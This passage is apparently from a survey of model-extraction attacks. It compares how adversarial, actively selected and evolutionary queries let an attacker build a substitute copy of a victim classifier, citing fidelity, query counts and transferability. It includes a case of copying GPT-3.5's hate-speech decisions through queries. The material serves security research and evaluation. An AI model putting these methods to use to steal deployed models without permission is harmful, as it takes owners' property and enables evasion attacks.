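| How the attacker makes queries | Agreement, digits | Agreement, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| One-step FGSM | 96.0% | 39.6% |
| Iterative FGSM | 95.9% | 45.2% |
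| One-step FGSM, random targets | 96.8% | 26.1% |
| Iterative FGSM, random targets | 96.7% | 50.8% |
| Random colour shifts | 88.9% | 63.9% |

On digits, all four gradient methods were within one point of each other, so iterative steps and random targets seem to account for less than a point of the 2.8-point lead over Papernot's method in the first table. Tuned training and a larger step of 64/255 probably account for the rest.

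Both the choice of query and the training method mattered more on traffic signs. With Papernot's kind of query, tuned training raised agreement by 22.7 points, from 16.9% with his training method to 39.6%. Iterative steps with random targets added another 11.2 points, but random targets without iterative steps lowered agreement by 13.5 points.

Colour shifts worked best on traffic signs, even though they use no gradients. The attacker changes every pixel in a colour channel by the same amount, which makes the picture more or less red, green or blue. Juuti and colleagues suggest that this helped because the photographs differ greatly in contrast, and shifting the colours made the attacker's seeds more like the victim's training images. A colour shift rarely turns one traffic sign into another, so the attacker might get part of this benefit without any queries by training on shifted copies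 that keep the original label.

Colour shifts were much less useful for fooling the victim afterwards. Only 27.5% of targeted adversarial examples worked, compared with 84.8% for the gradient method. On digits, where the images are greyscale and a shift changes only the brightness, colour shifts also produced lower agreement.

### How many synthetic queries is a real image worth?

Juuti and colleagues also trained substitutes on natural images alone. With 50 images per class, agreement was 93% on digits (500 images) and 47% on traffic signs (2,150 images). The gradient attack reached 47.6% on traffic signs but used 110,880 queries, about 52 times as many. All but 430 of those queries were synthetic.

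Both attackers can start from the same 430 images, which give 32.0% agreement. Adding 1,720 natural images raises this by 15 points, and adding 110,450 synthetic ones raises it by 15.6. On average, one more natural image raised agreement about as much as 64 adversarial queries. This rough ratio would be smaller for the gradient attack with the 25.5/255 step, which reached 50.8%, and it surely changes as either kind of query becomes less informative.

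The figure may even understate the value of real images. GTSRB contains series of up to 30 photographs of the same physical sign taken from different distances, so the 2,150 images probably showed far fewer signs. But the colour-shift attack, with only 430 real photographs, did better than the larger natural set, so synthetic queries can make up for a shortage of real images if the attacker alters the available ones suitably.

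This evidence suggests that an attacker with plenty of unlabelled photographs would do better to send them than to alter a few. Yu and colleagues' results don't contradict this, because they altered a new photograph for each query. They tested whether to alter an image before sending it, while Juuti and colleagues' attacker had run out of images and so had to create queries.

### The 2026 rerun

In 2026, Moshruba and Parsa reran the method of Papernot and colleagues and three of the methods from Juuti and colleagues, mainly to study spiking neural networks. The results below are for the conventional convolutional networks they also tested. The attacker saw only hard labels, started with ten seeds per class and could make up to 102,400 queries. The substitute had the same architecture as the victim but started with random weights. Each figure is the plain share of 10,000 test images on which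 the substitute and the victim made the same prediction, averaged over three runs.

| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot's method | 96.1% | 77.5% | 24.4% |
| Iterative FGSM | 87.0% | 78.7% | 22.6% |
| Iterative FGSM with random targets | 98.4% | 80.7% | 24.9% |
| Random colour shifts | 83.4% | 72.8% | 30.7% |
| *Victim's accuracy* | *98.5%* | *92.5%* | *80.2%* |

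Moshruba and Parsa's digit results are close to those of Juuti and colleagues. Random targets reached 98.4% and Papernot's method 96.1%, compared with 97.9% and 95.1% in the earlier work. In separate runs that tracked agreement over time, Moshruba and Parsa got 98.1% and 96.3%, so the difference of about two points seems stable on this dataset.

In Moshruba and Parsa's experiment on MNIST, iterative FGSM without random targets did much worse than Papernot's single step, although Juuti and colleagues had found almost no difference. A likely reason is the limit on perturbation size. Juuti and colleagues used the same limit for both methods, while Moshruba and Parsa gave the iterative queries a much smaller one (8/255) than Papernot's steps (25.5/255) or the random-target queries (64/255). Queries with larger limits did better on MNIST, so the experiment can't separate the effect of random targets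 from the effect of larger perturbations.

On Fashion-MNIST, the gradient methods beat colour shifts by 5 to 8 points, but even the best substitute disagreed with the victim on almost a fifth of the test images. The gap between random targets and Papernot's method was about 3 points.

Random targets helped more with targeted transferability than with fidelity. On MNIST, 50.3% of targeted adversarial examples worked against the victim when random targets were used, compared with 11.4% for Papernot's method. On Fashion-MNIST, the figures were 53.7% and 27.9%. Measuring only agreement on ordinary images would not show most of this difference.

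### Why did the attacks fail on CIFAR-10?

None of the attacks produced a useful copy of the CIFAR-10 classifier. Agreement stayed between 22.6% and 30.7% after more than 100,000 queries, while random guessing among the ten classes would give about 10%. Colour shifts again beat the gradient methods, but only by about 6 percentage points.

Unaltered photographs have done better with far fewer queries. In *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a substitute on random CIFAR-10 images labelled by a different victim. The substitute reached 35.38% fidelity with 1,000 queries and 46.54% with 4,000. Jagielski and colleagues had reached 87.37% with 4,000 queries and a stronger training method. The networks and training procedures differ too much for an exact comparison, but the results suggest that the shortage of real images limited fidelity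 more than the number of queries did.

Moshruba and Parsa generated all their synthetic queries from 100 photographs. A hundred handwritten digits cover a fair amount of the variety in handwriting, but ten photographs of dogs leave out most breeds, poses and backgrounds, and changing their pixels slightly doesn't add the missing ones. The adversarial queries can show where the victim's answer changes near those ten photographs, but the test set includes photographs of dogs that aren't close to any of them.

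The substitutes did learn something about the victim, but not what an attacker would normally want. With Papernot's method, the CIFAR-10 substitute agreed with the victim on 65.4% of uniform random inputs but only 24.4% of real photographs. This may be because the victim assigns most random inputs to a few classes, which would make its answers to them easy to copy. Agreement on random inputs varied by up to 18 points between runs, less than half of the 41-point gap.

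Pretraining might have prevented the failure. Juuti and colleagues noted that researchers who had extracted models for harder datasets such as CIFAR-10 used pretrained networks for both victim and substitute. The *CloudLeak* substitutes were also pretrained. A pretrained network already has features that detect fur, wheels and wings, so the attacker needs the victim's labels only to learn how those features relate to the classes.

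### From percentage points to queries saved

A gain in fidelity at a fixed query budget doesn't directly show how many queries the attacker saves. If we plot fidelity against the number of queries, with one curve for random images and one for adversarial queries, the gain is the vertical distance between the curves. The number of queries saved at a fixed fidelity is the horizontal distance, which depends on how steep the curves are.

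To calculate the saving, choose a target fidelity f and find the number of queries at which each curve reaches it. If the adversarial curve passes through fidelity F₁ at n₁ queries and F₂ at n₂ queries, with f between them, a straight line gives:

n = n₁ + (n₂ − n₁) · (f − F₁) / (F₂ − F₁)

The query saving can be expressed as a ratio: the number of random queries needed to reach fidelity f, divided by n, the number of adversarial queries needed to reach it. CloudLeak's table allows this calculation for task accuracy instead of fidelity. On flowers, 2,550 random images gave 79.22% accuracy. Carlini-Wagner gave 69.22% with 1,530 queries and 89.20% with 2,550, so by linear interpolation it would reach 79.22% at about 1,530 + 1,020 × 10.00/19.98 ≈ 2,040 queries. The attacker saves about 510 queries, a ratio of 1.2. At Microsoft's price of $7.65 for 2,550 queries, this saves about $1.53.

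The next table applies the same calculation to all four victims. The target is the accuracy that random images reached with the largest budget.

| Victim | Target accuracy | Random images | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | FeatureFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 70.03% | 2,150 | 2,000 (1.1×) | 1,840 (1.2×) | 1,580 (1.4×) |
| Flowers | 79.22% | 2,550 | 2,280 (1.1×) | 2,040 (1.2×) | 1,970 (1.3×) |
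| NSFW | 76.10% | 1,500 | 1,170 (1.3×) | 670 (2.2×) | under 500 (over 3×) |
| Emotions | 58.10% | 2,000 | 1,790 (1.1×) | 1,110 (1.8×) | 1,130 (1.8×) |

PGD saved between 7% and 22% of the queries, Carlini-Wagner between 14% and 55%, and FeatureFool between 23% and at least two-thirds. These savings would help an attacker with a strict query limit, but they are far smaller than the exponential advantage that bisection has over random queries in simple models.

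A large lead in percentage points can correspond to a small saving in queries. On traffic signs, FeatureFool's biggest lead over random images was 21.6 points, at 1,290 queries. The random-image curve was steep there, so random images would have caught up at about 2,040 queries, only 1.6 times as many. On NSFW images, FeatureFool's lead at 500 queries was about half as large, at 11.1 points, but random images had still not quite caught up at 1,500 queries, so matching FeatureFool would take them more than three times as many.

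The ratio can also depend on which query budgets the researchers tested. Yu and colleagues say that FeatureFool was 3.9 times quicker than Tramèr's line search on traffic signs, because the line search needed 5,000 queries to reach 25.17% accuracy and FeatureFool had passed that level by 1,290. But FeatureFool's accuracy at 1,290 queries was already 66.91%. Linear interpolation between its results at 430 and 1,290 queries suggests that it reached 25.17% at about 585 queries, which makes the ratio 8.5.

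A weak baseline can make the saving in queries look very large. In Moshruba and Parsa's MNIST runs, the substitute started at about 72% agreement after the seed queries, and Papernot's method brought it to 89.8% after 800 queries. Colour shifts reached only 83.4% after 102,400 queries, so Papernot's method saved at least a factor of 128 in queries. But an attacker learns very little about handwritten digits from a brightness change, and few attackers would choose it. Further queries also quickly became less useful. With Papernot's method, the first 700 synthetic queries added about 17 points, and the next 101,600 added about 6.5.

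If the baseline levels off below the target fidelity, it never reaches the target and the ratio has no finite value. *GraphIP-Bench* (2026), which compares attacks on networks that process graphs, avoids this by recording the query budget at which each attack reaches 90% of its own best fidelity. This measures how quickly an attack approaches its limit, but it can favour a poor attack. An attack that peaks at 50% fidelity and reaches 45% after 100 queries would look more efficient than one that reaches 90% after 500.

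How much boundary points help depends on the stage of the attack, even when the victim supplies them. In *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (2026), attackers copied simple linear classifiers using either labels alone or labels plus the nearest point across the victim's boundary. The points helped most when the number of queries did not exceed roughly the number of input features.

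When fidelity rises slowly with more queries, measurement noise affects estimates of queries saved more than estimates of fidelity gained. In Liang and colleagues' tests with RAFDB on Amazon, doubling the number of unaltered images from 1,024 to 2,048 raised fidelity by only 2.46 points, while the reported variation at 2,048 was ±3.81 points. At that slope, 3.81 points correspond to about 1,600 queries, more than three-quarters of the 2,048-query budget.

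## Do adversarial queries beat other ways of choosing what to ask?

An attacker who can download a large collection of photographs can send those instead of generating queries. On CIFAR-10, one team copied a victim model far more closely with 10,000 public photographs than another team did with over 100,000 adversarial queries made from 100 seed images. Adversarial examples can still help choose which photographs to send, but in the main test this raised fidelity by only about a point on average. Claims of much larger reductions in the number of queries come from comparisons with attacks that generate their own images and need millions of queries.

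### Sending unrelated photographs

The best-known attack of this kind is Knockoff Nets, which Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz introduced in 2019. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) describes an attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture, its training data or what its classes mean. The attacker samples pictures from ImageNet, a large public photo collection, and records the victim's soft labels. The substitute starts from a public pretrained network. According to the survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), later tests found that the attack worked well even when the two architectures differed, as long as both victim and substitute were pretrained.

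The attacker can draw the photographs at random or adapt the choice as answers arrive. The adaptive version uses ImageNet's category labels and draws more photographs from categories that have produced high rewards. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still uses this version as a test attack. Its reward is based on the loss, so a category's reward is higher when the substitute predicts the victim's answers badly. The attacker is looking for inputs on which the two models disagree, as with adversarial queries, but among natural photographs.

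*ACTIVETHIEF* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) measured the fidelity of substitutes trained on random ImageNet queries under harder conditions, with hard labels and training from scratch. With 10,000 queries, fidelity was 91.6% on MNIST, 63.8% on CIFAR-10 and 67.7% on GTSRB, a set of traffic signs. The MNIST figure is surprisingly high, since few ImageNet photographs look like handwritten digits.

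Random noise did much worse, reaching 20.6%, 10.6% and 45.5% even with 100,000 queries. Pal and colleagues show why in their *Supplementary material for ACTIVETHIEF* (2020). The digit classifier labelled 96% of the noise images "6", and the CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 98.4% of them "frog", so the attacker learned almost nothing about the other classes. Unrelated photographs vary enough to get a wider range of labels.

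In the 2026 rerun of Papernot's method, adversarial queries made from 100 CIFAR-10 photographs gave only 24.4% fidelity after 102,400 queries. The victims and networks differed from those in the other experiment, but that can hardly explain why the other experiment reached almost 40 points more with a tenth as many queries. Adversarial queries did better on MNIST, reaching 89.8% fidelity after 800 queries, close to what random photographs achieved with 10,000. A small set of starting images seems to be enough for digits but not for photographs of animals and vehicles.

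Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) says Jacobian-based augmentation succeeds only on small datasets. *D-ADD* (2025) says copies made with such queries are much less accurate than those from other attacks, and attributes this to the queries being designed to approximate the decision boundary instead of reproducing the victim's function. A shortage of real images explains the lower accuracy at least as well, because these attacks usually start from only a few seed images.

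### Choosing photographs with active learning

Pal and colleagues designed ActiveThief to choose better pictures than random sampling does. The attacker has 120,000 unlabelled ImageNet pictures and uses a tenth of the query budget on a random sample of them. The attacker then trains a substitute on the answers, uses it to predict labels for the remaining pictures, selects the next batch to query and retrains from scratch. This repeats for ten rounds. The attacker uses a fifth of the budget to label validation pictures, which help decide which version of the substitute to keep.

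Pal and colleagues compared several ways of selecting the next batch:

- Uncertainty sampling takes the pictures with the highest entropy, −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ, where pⱼ is the probability that the substitute gives to class j. With two classes, a 50–50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69 and a 95–5 prediction only 0.20.
- K-center selection aims for diversity. It repeatedly takes the picture whose predicted probabilities are furthest from those of every picture already chosen.
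- DeepFool-based selection takes the pictures that need the smallest change to alter the substitute's prediction.
- The combined strategy uses DeepFool to shortlist pictures near the boundary, then K-center to remove similar ones.

DeepFool-based selection uses adversarial examples to choose queries but doesn't send them to the victim model. The attacker runs DeepFool on every remaining image, records how far each one had to move to cross the substitute model's decision boundary, and discards the altered versions. The attacker then sends the victim model only the original images with the shortest distances.

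This differs from uncertainty sampling because a prediction's uncertainty doesn't measure the distance to the boundary. Suppose a two-class substitute gives two pictures the same score of 1, but the gradient has length 5 at one and 0.5 at the other. The predictions are equally uncertain, but DeepFool's first step estimates distances of 0.2 and 2, so only the first picture would be a strong candidate to query.

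The table shows fidelity on each victim's test set. The victims returned hard labels, and the attacker knew their architecture. The last column gives the average gain over random selection across all three victims and five budgets from 10,000 to 30,000 queries.

| Selection | MNIST, 10,000 | MNIST, 30,000 | CIFAR-10, 10,000 | CIFAR-10, 30,000 | GTSRB, 10,000 | GTSRB, 30,000 | Average gain (points) |
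|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 91.64% | 97.36% | 63.75% | 76.82% | 67.72% | 83.84% | – |
| Uncertainty | 94.64% | 97.38% | 63.36% | 76.75% | 67.30% | 85.49% | 0.4 |
| K-center | 95.80% | 97.95% | 64.20% | 78.26% | 70.89% | 85.93% | 1.8 |
| DeepFool | 95.75% | 97.80% | 62.49% | 77.00% | 72.71% | 83.98% | 1.3 |
| DeepFool and K-center | 95.40% | 98.18% | 61.52% | 78.36% | 70.79% | 86.71% | 1.8 |

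DeepFool-based selection beat uncertainty sampling in 10 of the 15 comparisons and led by 0.9 points on average. Almost all of that lead came from traffic signs, where it averaged 2.7 points. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the average difference was under 0.1 points. The results are also noisy. Adding 5,000 queries sometimes lowered fidelity, once by 0.7 points.

Diversity helped more, since k-center ignores the boundary and its average gain over random selection was as large as that of the combined strategy. The combined strategy had the highest fidelity in 8 of the 15 comparisons, so distance to the boundary may add something once the attacker has also removed similar pictures, but the effect is too small to show up in the averages. Measuring that distance also takes more computing than uncertainty sampling, which needs only one prediction per picture. DeepFool would need about 30 hours to process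 100,000 pictures at the speed that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured on a laptop for a CIFAR-10 network, and the attacker has to repeat this every round.

We can also measure these gains in queries saved. On traffic signs, random selection reached 83.84% fidelity with 30,000 queries. By linear interpolation, DeepFool-based selection would reach the same fidelity with about 22,100 queries and K-center with about 20,600, reducing the number of queries by factors of 1.4 and 1.5. The altered images in *CloudLeak* reduced queries on traffic signs by a factor of 1.1 to 1.4, measured by accuracy, so choosing photographs carefully seems to help about as much as altering them.

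Getting soft labels instead of hard labels improved fidelity far more than changing how the queries were selected. With 10,000 queries, soft labels raised the best strategy's fidelity from 64.20% to 77.29% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.71% to 86.90% on traffic signs. The traffic-sign result was slightly higher than any strategy reached with 30,000 hard-label queries.

### Combining uncertainty, diversity and disagreement

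*Marich* (Karmakar and Basu, 2023) also selects natural images from a public collection and uses only hard labels, but it applies three filters in turn. The attacker first keeps the images with the highest entropy. The attacker then calculates how each image's entropy would change with every pixel, groups images with similar gradients and keeps those nearest the centres of the groups. An adversarial attack could follow this kind of gradient, but Marich uses it only to identify similar images.

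The last filter selects images on which the victim and substitute are likely to disagree. The attacker can't check for disagreement on a new image without querying the victim, so Marich finds the past queries on which the substitute fits the victim's answers worst and sends the new candidates closest to those queries.

The results below compare Marich with the best of the other methods tested at the same budget. Those methods were random selection, K-center and three forms of uncertainty sampling. Karmakar and Basu didn't include adversarial queries among them.

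| Victim | Source of queries | Queries | Victim's accuracy | Marich | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | Handwritten letters | 1,863 | 90.82% | 73.98% | 52.60% |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | Handwritten letters | 6,317 | 94.83% | 86.83% | 82.51% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 8,429 | 91.82% | 56.11% | 40.66% |
| BERT, BBC News | Other news articles | 1,070 | 98.65% | 87.01% | 76.41% |

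These are task accuracies. Karmakar and Basu measure fidelity with the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and report that it was two to four times smaller for Marich than for its rivals. The CIFAR-10 accuracies imply that label fidelity was between 48% and 64% for Marich and at most about 50% for the best rival, so Marich almost certainly gave the closer copy.

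The size of the advantage is less certain because some published figures conflict. The paper's text gives 86.83% accuracy for copying a logistic regression model with 959 photographs, but its table gives 81.06% and lists 86.83% for the convolutional network. The accuracies of the competing methods also differ by one or two points between text and table. These differences are too small to overturn the 15-point lead on CIFAR-10, but they would matter for smaller leads.

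### Boundary search without gradients

An attacker who gets soft labels can also look for the victim's boundary directly, without a substitute. Biton Dor and Mirsky (2024), in *Efficient Model Extraction via Boundary Sampling*, use a search modelled on evolution:

1. The attacker sends the victim 20,000 images of random noise.
2. The attacker keeps the 6,000 images for which the victim's highest class probability is lowest.
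3. The attacker adds random noise to copies of these to make the next 20,000 images, and sends those.
4. After 30 or 40 generations, the attacker trains a substitute on all the queries and answers.

The highest class probability is about 50% at a boundary between two classes and about 33% where three classes meet. Selection therefore moves the search first towards boundaries, then along them to places where more classes meet. The method needs no real images, but it wouldn't work in this form with hard labels.

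Biton Dor and Mirsky claim that their attack needs 10 to 600 times fewer queries than existing methods. They base this on a comparison with three attacks that all use a generator, a neural network that turns random numbers into images. DFME uses no real data, while DeGAN and Black-Box Ripper make what Biton Dor and Mirsky call light assumptions about the victim's training data. The table shows each copy's task accuracy, with the number of queries in brackets.

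| Attack | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Ten monkey species |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | 58.5% (10 million) | 58.0% (10 million) | 61.7% (9.16 million) |
| DeGAN, better of two settings | 71.0% (12.21 million) | 70.0% (12.21 million) | 15.0% (12.21 million) |
| Black-Box Ripper | 83.0% (410 million) | 71.0% (604 million) | 63.0% (86 million) |
| Boundary search | 86.3% (0.62 million) | 74.6% (0.82 million) | 73.5% (1.41 million) |
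| *Victim* | *93.1%* | *82.5%* | *90.0%* |

These counts give a saving of between 6.5 times (DFME on monkeys) and 737 times (Black-Box Ripper on CIFAR-10). The copies were also more accurate, so this is a clear improvement on the three generators.

But attacks that use generators need unusually many queries. Some train the generator to produce images on which the victim and substitute disagree, which is also the aim of an adversarial query, but the generator starts out producing noise and has to learn to produce informative images. Karmakar and Basu say that the images typically start to make sense only after almost a million queries. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* puts the total at millions of queries for DFME and a similar attack, MAZE, compared with thousands for Knockoff Nets.

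An attacker with photographs would therefore gain far less than 600 times. ActiveThief reached 77.3% fidelity on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 soft-label queries. Boundary search, tested on a different victim, used 82 times as many queries to produce a copy with 74.6% accuracy, which puts the copy's fidelity between 57% and 92%.

Querying near the boundary also doesn't explain why Biton Dor and Mirsky's attack needs fewer queries than the generators. When they reversed the search's selection rule, so that it kept the images about which the victim was most confident, the attack used the same number of queries. They credit the evolutionary search itself for the attack's efficiency. The choice of images did affect accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, low-confidence images gave 86.3% and high-confidence ones 73.9%. The gap was smaller on monkeys (73.5% and 68.3%) and less than a point on CIFAR-10 (74.6% and 73.7%).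 With half of each kind, accuracy on monkeys fell to 60.7%, lower than with either kind alone, which is hard to explain if boundary points are simply more informative.

High-confidence images did better in the first few generations, which suggests that the substitute first needs clear examples of each class, at least if the attacker starts from noise. Each generation used 20,000 queries, so an attacker with a typical budget of under 50,000 would run out of queries before boundary points were likely to do better.

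Biton Dor and Mirsky also tested *CloudLeak*, for which they had to write their own code. Their version reached 67.1% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST and 36.2% on CIFAR-10 when it used related images, and 12% on monkeys, barely better than guessing among ten species. Yu and colleagues had reported far better results with about 3,000 queries, possibly because *CloudLeak* relies on pretrained substitutes, whereas Biton Dor and Mirsky describe theirs as uninitialised. Their results may therefore reflect that difference more than the value of adversarial queries.

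### Why text is harder

Gradient attacks on images rely on changing pixels by tiny amounts, which isn't possible with words. A language model first converts each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers, and the attacker can calculate how changing those numbers would affect the substitute model. But the altered numbers usually don't correspond to any word, and the victim accepts only text. Replacing them with the nearest real word may undo the effect or change the meaning of the sentence. The attacker could instead use gradients to rank replacement words, but would then have to swap whole words and couldn't stop just past a decision boundary as easily as with an image.

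For this reason, Pal and colleagues left DeepFool out of their text experiments. When they used sentences from Wikipedia as queries, K-center beat random selection in 14 of 15 comparisons. For example, with 10,000 hard-label queries to a classifier of IMDB film reviews, fidelity was 77.7% with K-center and 71.7% with random selection.

Dai, Lv and colleagues (2023) used far fewer queries in *MeaeQ*. They found that random Wikipedia sentences can produce very unbalanced answers, with one hate-speech detector giving one answer up to 30 times as often as the other. The attacker therefore filters for relevant sentences first, using a language model trained to estimate whether one statement follows from another. A sentence is kept if the model gives a probability of at least 95% that a statement such as "This is a movie review" follows from it. The attacker then groups the remaining sentences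 into as many clusters as there are queries to send, and picks the sentence nearest the centre of each.

The victims and substitutes were BERT models, a common type of pretrained language model, and the victims returned only hard labels. The table shows average fidelity over ten runs.

| Victim's task | Queries | Random | Uncertainty | MeaeQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 191 | 45.2% | 53.2% | 75.8% |
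| | 574 | 47.7% | 78.7% | 81.0% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 201 | 67.8% | 74.1% | 82.5% |
| | 536 | 78.6% | 82.8% | 86.5% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 120 | 53.4% | 56.3% | 65.3% |
| | 320 | 63.2% | 72.6% | 79.9% |
| News topics | 360 | 75.9% | 76.3% | 81.9% |
| | 960 | 82.3% | 84.0% | 85.3% |

The lead over uncertainty sampling was largest with very few queries, when the substitute model is probably too inaccurate to identify which sentences are uncertain. On hate speech, the lead fell from 22.6 points at 191 queries to 2.3 at 574.

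Where the sentences come from could matter more than how they are selected. When Dai and colleagues queried the IMDB victim with 120 random film reviews from the victim's training data, fidelity was 75.5%, ten points higher than with sentences MeaeQ selected from Wikipedia. The same number of random reviews from SST-2 gave 70.8%. With 320 queries, MeaeQ did better than the SST-2 reviews (79.9% against 76.5%) but not as well as the victim's training data (84.7%).

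Dai and colleagues also attacked a large language model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They instructed it to label sentences as hateful or not, then used its answers to about 1,531 queries to build a copy. Their best copy agreed with GPT-3.5 on 85.4% of test sentences, compared with 76.6% for uncertainty sampling and 59.8% for random sentences. Each figure is the best of ten runs, and the attack copied only this two-way decision.

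Neither team tested gradient-made queries on text, so these results can't show whether such queries would beat those chosen for relevance or diversity. Oliynyk and colleagues note that attacks on text models have moved from small classifiers to large language models, but they consider research beyond image classifiers too scattered to draw general conclusions about how to evaluate it.

### Why the published results don't give a ranking

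Even on image classifiers, few attacks are comparable. Oliynyk and colleagues sorted 47 papers by what the attacker knows. They distinguished four kinds of data: data from the same distribution as the victim's training set, other data for the same task, unrelated data, and no real data. They also distinguished three kinds of output (hard labels, soft labels, and explanations or gradients) and recorded whether the attacker knows the victim's architecture. This gives 24 settings. Six contain no papers, and no setting contains more than 11.

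The attacks in this comparison differ in the data and labels they used. Papernot and colleagues used original data and hard labels, and ActiveThief used unrelated data with either kind of label. DFME used no real data but needed soft labels. The table shows how much these conditions differ even when every victim is a CIFAR-10 classifier.

| Attack | Real images available | Labels | Queries | Result |
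|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot's method, 2026 rerun | 100 from CIFAR-10 | Hard | 102,400 | 24.4% fidelity |
| Random photographs | 120,000 from ImageNet | Hard | 10,000 | 63.8% fidelity |
| DeepFool-based selection | 120,000 from ImageNet | Hard | 10,000 | 62.5% fidelity |
| K-center | 120,000 from ImageNet | Soft | 10,000 | 77.3% fidelity |
| Marich | ImageNet | Hard | 8,429 | 56.1% accuracy |
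| Boundary search | None | Soft | 820,000 | 74.6% accuracy |
| DFME | None | Soft | 10 million | 58.0% accuracy |

Two attacks in the same setting may still differ in pretraining, which Oliynyk and colleagues had to leave out of their classification because so few papers report it. Of the 47 papers, 29 don't say whether the substitute was pretrained. Nine trained it from scratch, seven started with a pretrained network and two tried both. Only seven papers say whether the victim was pretrained. When a paper leaves this out, a reader could easily credit the queries with a gain that came from pretraining.

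Descriptions of the data can be misleading too. Some researchers call an attack "data-free" only if it uses no real images at any stage, while others allow real images for training the generator. A supposedly unrelated dataset may also include some of the victim's classes. For example, ImageNet contains many photographs of dogs, and "dog" is a CIFAR-10 class.

The query counts are also hard to compare. Most papers report the query budget, but an attack may have stopped improving long before reaching it. Oliynyk and colleagues suggest dividing the count by the size of the victim's training set. By that measure, ActiveThief used 0.2 queries per CIFAR-10 training image in its smallest test, and boundary search used 16.4. This makes it easier to compare attacks on victims with training sets of different sizes, but it doesn't correct for the type of answer the victim returns. In ActiveThief, switching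 from hard to soft labels added 13 points on CIFAR-10 without extra queries, about ten times the average gain from selecting photographs with DeepFool instead of at random.

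## Does the copy behave like the victim beyond the test set?

Queries near the boundary can change how a copy behaves on altered images while barely changing its fidelity on the test set. In one experiment, a copy made with natural queries and one made with altered queries both agreed with the victim on about 82% of test images. Under attack, the first classified only 2% of images correctly and the second 29%. Transferability, the usual measure of such changes, is hard to interpret because it also depends on the attack and on the two models' architectures.

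### What test inputs can miss

In the earlier example, the bank decides on income alone and the substitute has learned to decide on debt alone. Suppose income and debt are both scaled from 0 to 1 and add up to 1 for every real applicant. The bank approves incomes above 0.5 and the substitute approves debts below 0.5, so they agree on every real applicant and fidelity is 100%. But their boundaries are at right angles, so the bank would approve an applicant with an income of 0.6 and a debt of 0.6, while the substitute would refuse.

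Natural queries would never expose this error, however many the attacker sent, but a single adversarial query that changed only an applicant's debt would.

Real data probably resemble this example to some degree. Jagielski and colleagues point out that natural inputs tend to occupy a small, low-dimensional part of the input space, which makes it much easier to match the victim on those inputs than on all possible inputs. A thief who only wants to classify ordinary applicants can judge them on debt without losing accuracy, as long as the applicants stay the same. But if an attacker used the copy to look for applications that fool the bank, the ones it turned up would not work.

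### Transferability as an indirect test

In the bank example, transferability is zero although fidelity is 100%, so a low transfer rate can reveal a mismatch that the test set misses. A high transfer rate is weaker evidence that the boundaries match. When Juuti and colleagues trained a substitute on five images of each traffic sign, its agreement with the victim was about 18%, but 91% of its untargeted adversarial examples fooled the victim. With 50 images of each sign, agreement rose to 47% and transferability to 98%.

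An untargeted example succeeds if the victim assigns it to any of the other 42 classes, and the perturbation budget was 64/255, a quarter of the brightness range. Untargeted transferability was therefore close to its maximum before the attacker sent any synthetic queries. Targeted transferability reached only 25% with 50 images per class, which left more room for improvement.

The transfer rate also depends on how the evaluator makes the adversarial examples. For the same digit substitutes and the same budget, it was 24.4% with FGSM, 57.4% with iterative FGSM, and 40.6% with a version of iterative FGSM that carries momentum from step to step. Random noise of the same maximum size changed the victim's answer 7.5% of the time.

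Comparisons that keep the evaluation fixed are more informative, and they suggest that adversarial queries improve more than just test-set agreement. In Juuti and colleagues' digit tests with tuned training, one-step FGSM queries beat random brightness changes by only seven percentage points on agreement, but by 50 on untargeted transferability (77.0% against 27.0%).

### When the architectures differ

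Those experiments used the victim's architecture for the substitute, but many attackers wouldn't know it. Juuti and colleagues tested the effect of mismatched architectures using five networks, ranging from a one-layer linear model with 7,851 parameters to a five-layer convolutional network with 488,571. They attacked each network using each of the five as the substitute, with seven rounds of FGSM queries on MNIST, and averaged the results over ten runs.

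A substitute more complex than the victim rarely had lower agreement than a matching one. A simpler substitute did much worse, and its agreement was sometimes lower after the synthetic queries than before them. Transferability followed a different pattern, shown in the table, which converts the relative changes that Juuti and colleagues report into untargeted transfer rates.

| Victim | 1-layer substitute | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
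|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | **99%** | 99% | 65% | 53% | 61% |
| 2 layers | 19% | **65%** | 17% | 16% | 25% |
| 3 layers | 12% | 12% | **78%** | 40% | 37% |
| 4 layers | 10% | 15% | 27% | **36%** | 36% |
| 5 layers | 5% | 5% | 11% | 17% | **16%** |

Transferability was lower in 19 of the 20 mismatched pairs than with matching architectures (in bold). The drop was less than 1% of the matched rate in two of those pairs, and about a quarter or more in the other 17. Against the two-layer victim, for example, transferability was 65% with a matching substitute and 16% with a four-layer one.

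Agreement and transferability can thus move in opposite directions when the attacker changes the copy's architecture, and a high transfer rate can reflect a lucky choice of architecture. Transfer rates for different victims aren't comparable, since they ranged from 16% to 99% even when the copy and victim shared an architecture. The 2026 rerun by Moshruba and Parsa also used matching architectures, so an attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture would probably get lower transfer rates.

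### Boundary points from the teacher's own gradients

Research on knowledge distillation offers a more direct test of whether boundary points improve a copy. In distillation, a small network (the student) learns to imitate a larger one (the teacher). The same person usually owns both, and can use the teacher's gradients to find points on the teacher's own boundary. Heo, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Knowledge Distillation with Adversarial Samples Supporting Decision Boundary*, start from a training image x and choose another class. If L is the teacher's score for the image's class minus its score for the other class, they repeat the step

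xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − η(L + c) · ∇L / ‖∇L‖₂

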